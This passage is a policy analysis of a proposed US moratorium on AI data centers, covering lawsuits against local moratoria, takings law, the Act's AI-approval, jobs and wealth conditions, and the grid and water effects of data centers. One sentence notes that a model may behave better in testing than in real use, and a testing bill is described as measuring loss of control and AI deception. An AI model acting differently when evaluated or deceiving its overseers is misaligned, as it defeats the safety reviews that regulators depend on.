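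The tradition of local control could still give some owners a narrower argument. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court said that Congress must use "exceedingly clear language" to significantly change the balance between federal and state power over private land. The command that construction may not "commence or proceed" is clear, but the terms "at scale" and "upgrading" are ambiguous. The owner of a 5 MW university cluster could therefore ask a court to read those terms narrowly, without claiming that the whole Act is invalid.

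### What the county lawsuits argued

Developers have already sued over local moratoria, with mixed results.

Hill County's commissioners voted three to two on 12 May 2026 for a pause of up to one year. RCM Hill sued in federal court two weeks later. It argued mainly that Texas counties have only the powers the state gives them, and that no law gave Hill County the power to impose the pause. According to the complaint, the county judge, who heads the county government, told the hearing "it's illegal" before he voted in favor. The county attorney also advised the commissioners that they lacked the authority.

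The commissioners rescinded the moratorium before a court ruled on its validity. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that they voted unanimously on 4 June to replace it with a checklist for developers. KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026) attributes the decision to fear that taxpayers would have to pay damages. RCM Hill had estimated that the county could owe more than $100 million, though the company had invested nearly $1 million.

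Chatham County adopted a 12-month moratorium on 11 February. According to its website, the county wants to study noise, pollution and suitable standards before it permits any projects. Eco TIP West sued in April. Its *Complaint* (2026) relies on an October 2025 zoning document in which the county confirmed that a data center was allowed on the land without further approval. The company argues that this gave it a "vested right", a legal entitlement to finish a project under the rules in force when it got its permit. It says it spent over $11 million in reliance on county and state approvals.

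Imperial County's supervisors unanimously froze data center projects on 16 June (Suzuki, 2026, *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium*). The freeze was initially for 45 days, and the board later extended it. California law allows such an emergency freeze only if the county finds a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The developer pointed out that the county had written mostly of "concerns" and "potential harms". A court agreed that the evidence was insufficient and struck down the moratorium (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). The county is now working on a replacement.

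The developer still faced a legal obstacle to construction after its victory. Suzuki (2026) reported in *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* that a judge had ruled earlier in September that the county illegally shielded the project from state environmental review.

A fourth case raises constitutional arguments that the others do not emphasize. Hexa Builders sued Monroe Township, New Jersey, for $300 million after the town banned data centers and rejected the company's application. The claims include equal protection and free speech, and the case has moved to federal court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026).

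Many of these arguments would be useless against an act of Congress:

| Argument | Where developers raised it | Against the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The county had no power under state law | Hill | Does not apply |
| The county failed to find an immediate threat | Imperial | Does not apply |
| State law protects existing permits | Chatham | Does not bind Congress |
| The halt violates due process | Hill, Chatham | Applies, but weak |
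| The halt takes property without compensation | Hill | Applies |
| The ban violates equal protection or free speech | Monroe | Applies, but probably weak |

The Imperial ruling shows that Congress would face a much easier test than California's. The Act's findings might well fail California's test, but Congress does not have to meet it. To satisfy due process, an economic law normally needs only a rational connection to a legitimate goal, and judges rarely find that an act of Congress lacks one.

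Federal agencies have less freedom than Congress to impose a moratorium, because courts can require them to justify it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, and a federal judge blocked it because the department had not justified such a broad halt. Congress itself would impose the moratorium in section 3(b), so owners could not challenge it on that ground.

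Against the equal protection claim, the Act would have to meet only the same low standard, since courts don't give data center developers special protection. The outcome of a free speech claim is harder to predict. Courts generally treat building rules as limits on conduct rather than speech, but in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press. An AI company could similarly argue that the Act singles out equipment for producing text and images. That would be an ambitious argument, since the hardware test applies whatever the computers are used for.

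Two more claims that WilmerHale's *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (2026) lists against state laws would not work against a moratorium enacted by Congress. One is that a state has burdened interstate commerce without permission from Congress, and the other is that federal law overrides the state's rule.

### Would the government owe compensation?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". This covers land the government seizes for a road, but a regulation can also be a taking if it goes too far, even though the owner keeps the property. The owners' most serious claim against the Act would be that it is a taking of this second kind.

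Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the government usually has to compensate an owner if a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of their land. Few data center owners could show that, because they could still sell the land, farm it or build a warehouse on it. They could also build a large data center that falls outside the Act's definition.

Most claims would therefore depend on *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower on top of it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court weighed the economic impact on the owner, the interference with "distinct investment-backed expectations" and the character of the government's action, and found no taking. The owner could still run the terminal as it had for decades and earn a reasonable return.

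An owner could argue economic impact with figures like RCM Hill's. The company had contracts to buy farmland for about $100,000 an acre, and the county appraised most of it at $7,100 an acre. Without a data center, the land would be worth about 93% less than the contract price. Even a loss that large might not be enough, because *Penn Central* cited earlier cases in which owners lost 75% and 87.5% of their property's value and received nothing. RCM Hill also had only contracts to buy the land, and in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a company whose steel contract became worthless when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output.

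A company with a half-built data center has a stronger case. It owns the site, has its permits and has spent money on a structure that may be hard to use for anything else. The construction is also evidence that it expected to be able to finish. The government would reply that anyone who started after Sanders called for a halt in December 2025 knew the risk. That argument seems weak, since members of Congress propose many laws that never pass, and it would not apply to a company that started earlier.

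The length of the halt would matter a great deal. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners around Lake Tahoe demanded payment for moratoria that had stopped them from building for 32 months while a regional agency wrote a land-use plan. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban on all use is not automatically a taking and that courts should weigh such cases under *Penn Central*. It reasoned that a temporary ban does not make land worthless, because the land's value recovers when the ban ends.

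This reasoning supports a fixed pause better than it supports the Act. A buyer can estimate the value of a site that will be usable in a year, but not one whose date depends on whether Congress agrees on job losses and the distribution of wealth. The Tahoe agency was also using the time to write rules for the land, while the Act assigns nobody to draft the laws that would end the halt. The Court added that moratoria of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". New York's pause and the Chatham and Hill moratoria all stayed within a year.

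Even so, an indefinite halt is not automatically a taking. A court that heard a case six months after enactment might treat the halt as temporary, because Congress could end it at any time. The government could also cite *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). During the Second World War, federal officials ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that workers and equipment could go elsewhere. The order had no end date and lasted more than two years. The Supreme Court held that the owners were not entitled to compensation, partly because the government had not occupied or used the mines. But the Court also relied heavily on the war, and the Act does not respond to a comparable emergency.

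Developers with bare land would probably lose in court, while some with half-built projects could have a real chance if the halt lasted for years. Companies that lease federal land for data centers might have a separate claim for breach of contract. In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court ordered the government to refund $156 million to two oil companies after a new law delayed their plans to drill on federal leases.

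Owners would bring takings claims against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, where they could win money but not permission to resume construction. The Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts should generally not block a government action as a taking when compensation is available. If Congress later repealed the Act, the government would still have to pay for the period in which a taking was in effect, under *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987). The Act sets aside no money for this, so successful claims would normally be paid from the permanent federal fund for court judgments.

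## What would Congress have to enact on AI safety, jobs and wealth?

The first two conditions for lifting the moratorium, in section 3(b)(1)(A) and (B) of the Act, concern the AI industry rather than its data centers. Condition (A) requires federal approval of AI products before their release, and condition (B) requires that workers share in the gains from AI and robotics. Construction would therefore remain paused until Congress had decided how to regulate AI and how to distribute some of the wealth it creates. Congress could do this in separate laws, since the U.S. Senate text refers to "1 or more laws".

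Condition (A) is easier to meet than condition (B) because it requires a procedure. The government must review and approve products "for the purpose of ensuring" that they are safe, so a law that created a serious review process could qualify even if a dangerous product was later approved. Condition (B) requires that the gains "will benefit workers", an economic result that Congress can't guarantee.

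The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, says that later legislation "is not limited to" these safeguards. The bill has no such wording, so Congress would only have to enact the listed conditions and expressly end the moratorium.

### "Safe and effective"

"Safe and effective" is the standard for medicines. Since 1938, federal law has required companies to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. The company runs most of the tests itself, first on a small group of people and then on larger groups of patients, usually comparing the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff check the results and decide whether to approve the drug. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. A drug with serious side effects, such as chemotherapy, can still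 count as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label.

A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent of that label. The same model can write software, tutor a child and answer medical questions. Reviewers could not test every use. If they tested only the uses the developer named, a company could get approval for a harmless use and let customers discover the others. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but they are trained and licensed, while anyone can use a chatbot.

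The word "effective" also conflicts with another part of condition (A). An ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects without helping them, so it makes sense for the FDA to reject it. With AI, the most effective products may be those that replace the most workers. A program that does the work of half a firm's accountants is effective, but it arguably threatens "the health and well-being of working families", which is also a reason to refuse approval. The Act doesn't explain how a reviewer should weigh effectiveness against that threat.

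### Products, updates and open weights

The Act does not define "artificial intelligence products". Condition (A) also lacks the "at scale" limit in the definition of an AI data center, so a literal reading includes even phone keyboards that predict the next word. An agency that had to approve every piece of software containing AI would have to review far more products than the roughly 50 entirely new drugs the FDA approves in a typical year.

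A later law could define the term more narrowly, perhaps to cover only the most powerful models, though someone might argue that this would not meet the condition. Congress would also have to decide what to review when one company builds on another's model. If a software firm uses an OpenAI model in a tool that writes up doctors' notes, the government could review the model, the tool or both. Reviewing only models would take much less work but would miss dangers specific to a particular use.

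Updates are another problem, because companies often change their models after release. In 2022, Congress addressed a similar problem for medical devices that contain AI by letting manufacturers include a plan for future changes in their applications. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This works for a device with a specific purpose, but such a plan would be harder to write for a general-purpose model whose next version may have abilities its developer did not predict.

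Condition (A) requires approval only before release, so it doesn't cover products already on the market or models that a company uses only internally. The exclusion of internal models could matter a lot, because a company could use a model it never released to speed up its AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

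Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and modify them. Publishing the weights would presumably count as releasing the model, but users could remove the safeguards on which the agency had based its approval, and nobody could recall the copies. The government would also have little control over a foreign developer that published a model without applying for approval.

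Requiring permission to publish weights could also violate the First Amendment. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a license to publish encryption software online. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it isn't binding. Weights are also less like human expression than source code, which programmers write and read.

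### Proving that a product does not threaten humanity

The bill says that approved products must not threaten "the future of humanity" and makes this part of what the government must review. The sponsors' summary instead uses the phrase in a separate sentence about what AI executives must not be allowed to do.

Drug trials can't provide this sort of proof, though they are good at measuring harms that happen fairly often. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which is three divided by the number of patients. Researchers can't use this method to estimate the risk that an AI product ends civilization, because they can't run thousands of trials and count how often it happens.

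Nuclear regulators have a similar problem because severe accidents are too rare to give a reliable rate. Engineers instead estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply fails, then combine those rates to estimate how often a reactor's core would be damaged. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for core damage is no more than once in 10,000 years of operation for each reactor. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates.

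Reviewers would have to rely on indirect evidence. They could test whether a model can help someone design a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether its safeguards hold up against skilled attackers. If a model can't do anything very dangerous, it probably isn't much of a threat. Otherwise, approval would depend on how much reviewers trusted its safeguards. A model may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

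Congress would also need to decide how much risk is acceptable. The findings cite Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe, but that estimate is for AI in general, and experts have no agreed way to work out one product's share of it. The agency might have to reject every powerful model if "do not threaten" means no risk at all, but might approve nearly all of them if it means no demonstrated risk.

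### What the government already does

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. By comparison, the FDA usually takes most of a year to review a new drug.

In practice, companies have had less choice than "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, concluded from these events that the government was in effect licensing models.

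The government has therefore shown that it can keep a model off the market, which is also what condition (A) would require. But companies and the public know little about how it makes these decisions, a situation that The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) described in early November. None of this would help end the moratorium, because the Act requires an enacted law and an executive order isn't one.

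### Can a law prevent job displacement?

Condition (B) requires Congress to do two things. Clause (i) requires "policies in place to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence", and clause (ii) requires that the public share the wealth of Big Tech companies. The rule about union jobs at data centers is in condition (C).

To prevent displacement outright, Congress would have to ban employers from replacing workers with AI. Some unions have won such limits by contract, including dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, whose agreement bars fully automated terminals. A national rule for office work would be much harder to enforce. An employer could leave jobs unfilled when people quit, and a new company that relied on AI from the start would have no workers to displace.

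Clause (i) calls for policies to prevent displacement but doesn't say they must succeed in every case, so it may allow some job losses. Retraining and unemployment benefits alone would probably not meet the requirement to "prevent" displacement, because they help people who have already lost their jobs. Congress would come closer with measures that gave employers a reason to keep workers, such as a tax on automation or subsidies for shorter hours instead of layoffs.

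### What the employment data show

How much Congress would need to do depends on how many jobs AI is eliminating, and researchers disagree about that. Sanders's committee staff estimated in October 2025 that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years, including those of 89% of fast food workers. The staff asked ChatGPT how much of each occupation's work the technology could do, so the figures are weak evidence of what employers will do.

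The figure of more than 54,000 layoffs that Ocasio-Cortez cited in March seems to come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. The firm categorizes layoffs by the reasons employers give. An employer might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or replace people without mentioning AI, so the true number of layoffs caused by AI could be lower or higher.

Payroll records provide better evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used data from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't. The first version of the study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers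 adjusted for problems that affected a whole firm, so a general slump at technology companies is a less likely explanation for the fall among young workers.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study, found much less. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The first version ruled out average effects larger than 1%. But the records ended in 2024, before AI systems could do long tasks with little supervision, and the youngest workers could have had losses even if the average effect was small.

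A more recent study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US suggests a larger change in the United States. It found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, Axios reported in November 2026. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers named AI as a possible cause, but a comparison with an old trend can't separate the effects of AI from those of higher interest rates or pandemic overhiring.

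The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the ADP results for young workers fit that explanation. If the explanation is right, a ban on AI layoffs would not address most of the problem. Clause (i) may not address it either, because someone who was never hired has not obviously suffered "displacement".

### Sharing the wealth

Clause (ii) covers "the wealth generated by those companies", meaning Big Tech companies, a term the Act doesn't define. The clause isn't limited to wealth from AI, so it could include profits from phones and online shopping. It also sets no amount, so a new tax that raised a few dollars per person would technically share the wealth, although the sponsors intend more than that.

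Reason's *AI relies on data centers* (2026) rejects the assumption that, without government intervention, only the owners will gain. AI companies make money by selling services that customers value at more than their price, so customers gain too. There is good evidence that innovation usually works this way. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the postwar United States had kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers.

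That is a strong argument against the idea that only billionaires benefit from AI, but it doesn't address the sponsors' worry about workers. Someone who loses a $60,000 job gains little from a cheaper chatbot, and Nordhaus's average doesn't show who lost out. Consumer benefits also wouldn't satisfy clause (ii), which requires a law that shares the companies' wealth.

### Bills that could meet the conditions

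Sens. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed compulsory testing of AI. Sanders has introduced bills to ban superintelligence, to give the public half of the largest AI companies and, in 2024, to shorten the working week. None of the four would meet both conditions:

| Bill | (A) Approval | (B)(i) Jobs | (B)(ii) Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Review only | No | No |
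| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Mostly, for the most powerful systems | No | No |
| Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act | No | Partly | No |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | No | Barely | Yes, for AI companies |

**Testing.** The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released a system, including as open source, without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

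The program would measure the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, deception by the AI, and significant harm to civil liberties or labor markets. These risks are much of what condition (A) addresses. But the developer would only receive a report, and a company that cooperated fully could release its system without approval, even if the report described it as dangerous. The bill would direct the Secretary of Energy to recommend a permanent oversight system, possibly with licenses, within 360 days, but Congress would need to pass another law to create it. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

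A larger AI proposal from Sen. Blackburn's office contains an evaluation program with the same name. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed federal oversight of the most advanced AI. The full name of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) refers to transparency, independent evaluation and reporting, but the act would meet condition (A) only if it also required approval.

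**Superintelligence.** Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It comes much closer to condition (A). The bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

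The threshold is a tenth of Hawley and Blumenthal's, but it would still leave many AI products without review. It would probably also miss more capable systems over time, as developers learned to train them with less computing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, sets a goal of "safe and secure" AI but includes no test of effectiveness and nothing on jobs or wealth.

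The bill might also ban many of the systems that condition (A) would have the government review. It prohibits any system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason points out that the sponsors have said today's models can do this, which would make the leading models illegal. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, but a ban that narrow wouldn't meet condition (A) because it would not create an approval system.

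The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, which lapsed at the end of the last Congress, would have lowered the overtime threshold from 40 to 32 hours a week over four years, without a cut in weekly pay. Employers might have hired more people to cover the remaining hours, but the same pay for 32 hours raises the cost of each hour by 25%, which also gives employers a reason to automate. Overtime law also exempts many salaried professionals, who hold many of the white-collar jobs that AI will eliminate, according to the Moratorium Act's findings.

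Sanders has also called for a "robot tax" on companies that replace workers. It would fit clause (i) better, but Congress would have to decide which software it covered, such as AI agents or spreadsheets. A simpler option would be to tax labor and equipment more equally. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the effective US tax rate was more than 25% on labor and about 5% on equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts.

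**Public ownership.** Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, of 50% of the equity of any AI company with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. A company paying in new shares would have to issue as many as already existed, halving each current owner's stake. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, companies that also run other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business, so the public would own half of only the AI part. This is narrower than clause (ii) read literally, but the bill would otherwise easily satisfy the clause.

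Sen. Bernie Sanders' office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Quartz (2026) reported that the fund would have to pay out 5% as a dividend, which Sanders projects at more than $1,000 per person each year. This matches the fund's expected size, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But the dividend would depend on the stock prices of a single industry, and would halve if they did. The fund might also have to sell shares to pay it, because fast-growing companies often pay their owners little or no cash.

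The fund would do less to satisfy clause (i). A seven-person commission would vote the public's shares and could oppose decisions that hurt workers. But most of the people AI displaces would work for banks, retailers and other customers of the AI companies, and the fund would not own any part of those businesses.

Public ownership could also make condition (A) harder to carry out well. The government would own half of each company whose products it had to approve, and every American would receive a larger dividend when those companies did well. An agency that rejected a major product could reduce the value of the fund by billions of dollars. Congress could protect the reviewers by making their agency independent of the fund, but the politicians who set the agency's budget would still answer to voters who wanted their dividends.

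## What would later data centers have to do for consumers, the environment, communities and workers?

Under condition (C), Congress would have to pass laws covering every AI data center that a company builds or upgrades after the moratorium ends. These laws would have to ensure that the data center does not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receives no government subsidy, and creates union jobs, and that affected communities have the power to reject it.

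None of the five rules would apply to an existing data center unless its owner upgraded it. After an upgrade, the U.S. Senate text would apply the rules to the whole data center, not only the new equipment. The Act could therefore discourage owners from installing more efficient cooling systems even after the moratorium ended, because they would have to seek local approval and give up a state tax break.

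### Consumers' bills

Clause (i) requires that a site "does not increase utility or electricity bills of consumers". This covers water, gas and sewer bills as well as electricity. It sets no minimum, so an increase of a cent a month would break the rule. Electricity bills depend on how much a household uses as well as its rate, and they rise in a hot summer with or without a new data center. A regulator would therefore have to estimate what bills would have been without the site.

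State or local regulators approve electricity rates that let a utility recover the cost of generating power and delivering it over the grid. If the utility builds a substation and power lines to serve a data center, the regulators have to decide which customers pay for them.

Suppose a utility sells half of its electricity to 1 million households and the other half to businesses. Its grid costs $900 million a year and customers pay in proportion to their use, so each household pays $450. A data center then opens and accounts for a tenth of the utility's sales, which leaves 45% each for households and other businesses. Serving the data center requires new equipment that costs $200 million a year.

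| Annual payment for the grid | All customers share the new cost | The data center pays the new cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | $110 million | $290 million |
| Other businesses | $495 million | $405 million |
| All households | $495 million | $405 million |
| Each household | $495 | $405 |
| Change for each household | +$45 | −$45 |

Households save money in the last column because the data center also takes on a tenth of the old costs. They would save even if costs were shared, as long as the new equipment cost less than $100 million a year. A data center can therefore raise or lower bills, depending on how much the utility has to build and who pays for it.

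The savings last only while the data center stays open. Power lines last for decades, and if the company leaves after five years, the remaining customers may have to finish paying for them. A utility can also build for a data center that never opens. Lawson and colleagues cite an investment bank's estimate that only about 50–60% of the data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time. Some regulators have responded with special rates for very large customers, known as large-load tariffs. In Ohio, the utility AEP must charge large new data centers for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

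A tariff like this does not control the price of the power itself. In much of the country, generators compete in auctions, and higher demand brings more expensive power plants into use, which raises the price for everyone who buys from that market. So a data center could pay for every wire and transformer it needs and still raise its neighbors' bills.

This seems to have happened in PJM, the market that serves more than 65 million people in the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. PJM holds auctions to ensure that enough power plants will be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the cost of the auction for 2025–26 to data centers. Lawson and colleagues say more cautiously that data centers appear to be one of several causes of the region's recent price increases.

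National evidence up to 2025 is more favorable to data centers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that retail electricity prices rose from 2019 to 2025 mainly because of utilities' spending on the grid, mostly to replace old equipment and protect against disasters. Prices generally fell in the states where data center demand grew most, although in some they rose or stayed the same. According to Lawson and colleagues, other studies of the period reached similar conclusions.

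The researchers' explanation may be the one in the example above, with the same costs spread over more sales. But developers prefer places with cheap, plentiful power, so prices in those states might have fallen anyway. A statewide average can also fall while household prices rise, if industrial customers get a discount.

Studies of future costs are less reassuring. A 2026 modeling study led by North Carolina State University found that growth in data centers and cryptocurrency mining could raise average electricity costs by 6% to 29% nationally, and by up to 57% in some regions. A 2025 study led by Carnegie Mellon University put the national increase by 2030 at 8%. That figure is for the cost of generation, which is only part of a bill, although the study's title refers to "electricity bills". If generation made up half of a household's bill, an 8% increase in its cost would raise the bill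 by 4%.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Many utilities had spare capacity in 2019, and a new customer could help pay for it. Some markets now have little left, so a new data center there is more likely to require a new power plant. Past findings are therefore weak evidence that future sites would meet clause (i), and the models disagree too much to show how far those sites would fall short.

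Companies could reduce the problem by using less power at peak times. Utilities build the grid for a few very hot afternoons and very cold nights, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. A data center that paused some of its work or switched to backup power during those peak hours might not need much new infrastructure. In Texas, the forecast for peak demand in summer 2026 was 3.7 gigawatts lower than a year earlier, because grid operators could cut off more data centers in an emergency. Google has warned of limits to this approach, because hospitals and other customers need its services to be reliable.

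The *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, contains the most detailed attempt to measure a data center's effect on electricity bills. It would apply to data centers of 20 MW or more, except those that major federal agencies own or run. An existing site could stay on the grid for up to ten years if it obtained a "Zero Rate Effect Certificate" from the Secretary of Energy every year.

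The Secretary would first study how the utility had divided the cost of connecting the site, how much the site added to peak demand, and how it affected local and regional power prices. If rates would otherwise rise, the company could still get a certificate by paying credits to offset the increase. This is a workable version of clause (i), though the result would depend heavily on how the Secretary modeled the grid without the data center.

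New data centers could not use the certificates. They would have to get all their power from sources separate from the grid, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. This would keep them from raising the cost of the grid, but they also wouldn't help pay for it, so households would lose the possible $45 saving in the example. Omaar argues in *The Grid Act Is the Wrong Way to Protect Consumers from Price Spikes* that it would be better to modernize how the grid manages large customers.

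Going off the grid might not satisfy clause (i). Developers who plan to generate power on site mostly choose natural gas. If enough of them do, gas prices could rise, which would increase heating bills and the cost of electricity from gas plants.

On 4 March 2026, President Trump announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" the energy they need and pay its full cost. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI were among the first to agree. More than 300 organizations had joined by August, but the pledge has no enforcement mechanism.

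The House voted 417 to 3 in September to put parts of the pledge into law. The Ratepayer Protection Act would require states to consider a standard under which data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, as Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) explained. States would have one year to start considering the standard and two years to finish, and they could then reject it. Of the Moratorium Act's original House sponsors, only Tlaib voted against the bill.

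The bill stalled in the Senate on 30 September, when a procedural vote of 57 to 43 fell short of the 60 needed (Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026)). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called it "toothless" and said his party wanted a mandatory rule. Many states are already moving toward large-load tariffs, and analysts quoted in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) expected the bill to "largely reinforce" that change. The bill would not meet clause (i), because it would let every state do nothing and so would not ensure anything about utility bills.

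Sen. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, has a stronger proposal that would require data centers to finance the grid infrastructure they need. Even that proposal would not resolve data centers' effect on power prices.

### Climate and the environment

Clause (ii) requires that a site "does not exacerbate the threat of climate change or harm the environment". This apparently allows no harm at all, whereas most environmental laws allow some up to a limit. For example, a factory may release a certain amount of pollution under a Clean Air Act permit and discharge a certain amount of waste under a Clean Water Act permit.

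No large building could meet that standard if a court read it literally. Even if a data center ran entirely on its own new solar panels and batteries, its builders would have to clear land, and making the concrete, steel and chips would release carbon dioxide. The site would probably also have emergency diesel generators, which the operator would need to run occasionally as a test.

Congress has set an absolute standard like this before. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 law, banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that regulators could not exempt pesticide residues that posed a negligible risk. In 1996, Congress replaced the rule for pesticides with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. A later data center law could similarly count only significant effects as harm, but someone could argue that it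 fell short of clause (ii).

**Clean power.** The climate change part of the clause is easier to deal with than the rest, because a company can make up for emissions in one place by cutting them in another, but the accounting is difficult. Many technology companies sign power purchase agreements, which are contracts to buy the output of a particular wind or solar farm. The farm feeds its electricity into the grid, and the data center draws the same mix of power as everyone else. A company that buys enough solar power to match its data center's use over a year may still depend on gas plants every night.

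A stricter rule could require data centers to use new clean power generated in the same region and hour that they use it. This would come close to preventing an increase in emissions from electricity. But critics could still object that a solar farm built for a data center might otherwise have replaced a coal plant. That objection holds only if the developer would have built the farm anyway.

Few of the sites now planned would pass such a test. An industry analysis cited by Lawson and colleagues found that natural gas was by far the most common choice for new on-site power. Gas plants can run whenever a data center needs them, and a developer can build one in one to three years. A 100 MW data center that ran on gas around the clock would use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. An efficient gas plant releases about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so powering the data center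 would emit about 350,000 tons, as much as 76,000 typical cars emit in a year. The Carnegie Mellon study projected that growth in data centers and cryptocurrency mining could raise emissions from US power generation by about 30% by 2030.

Clauses (i) and (ii) can therefore conflict. A private gas plant protects households from the cost of new power lines but adds to emissions and can pollute the air nearby. An all-clean supply avoids most of those emissions and pollution but may need long transmission lines, and regulators then have to decide how to divide the cost.

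**Water.** US data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, according to a study cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). The CRS report puts this at roughly 2% of US water consumption, which looks far too high, because 17 billion gallons a year is about 47 million a day and public water systems alone withdraw around 39 billion a day.

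Data centers' local water use matters more than their national total. Google's data centers use nearly 30% of the water in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, and their consumption tripled in five years. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a typical 100 MW data center uses about 530,000 gallons a day, including water used off site. About 190,000 gallons of that is used on site, roughly as much as 630 households use. The effect on the environment depends on whether the area has water to spare, and demand for cooling peaks on hot days, when other users need more water too.

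Operators can use much less water, but this usually takes more electricity. Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water. Air-cooled chillers need no water, but one vendor estimates that water-cooled systems can use as little as half the electricity. Saving water makes sense in a desert with plenty of solar power, but in a wet region that relies on coal, it may be better to evaporate more water and burn less coal. Because both choices do some harm, a regulator who had to prevent all harm could not approve either.

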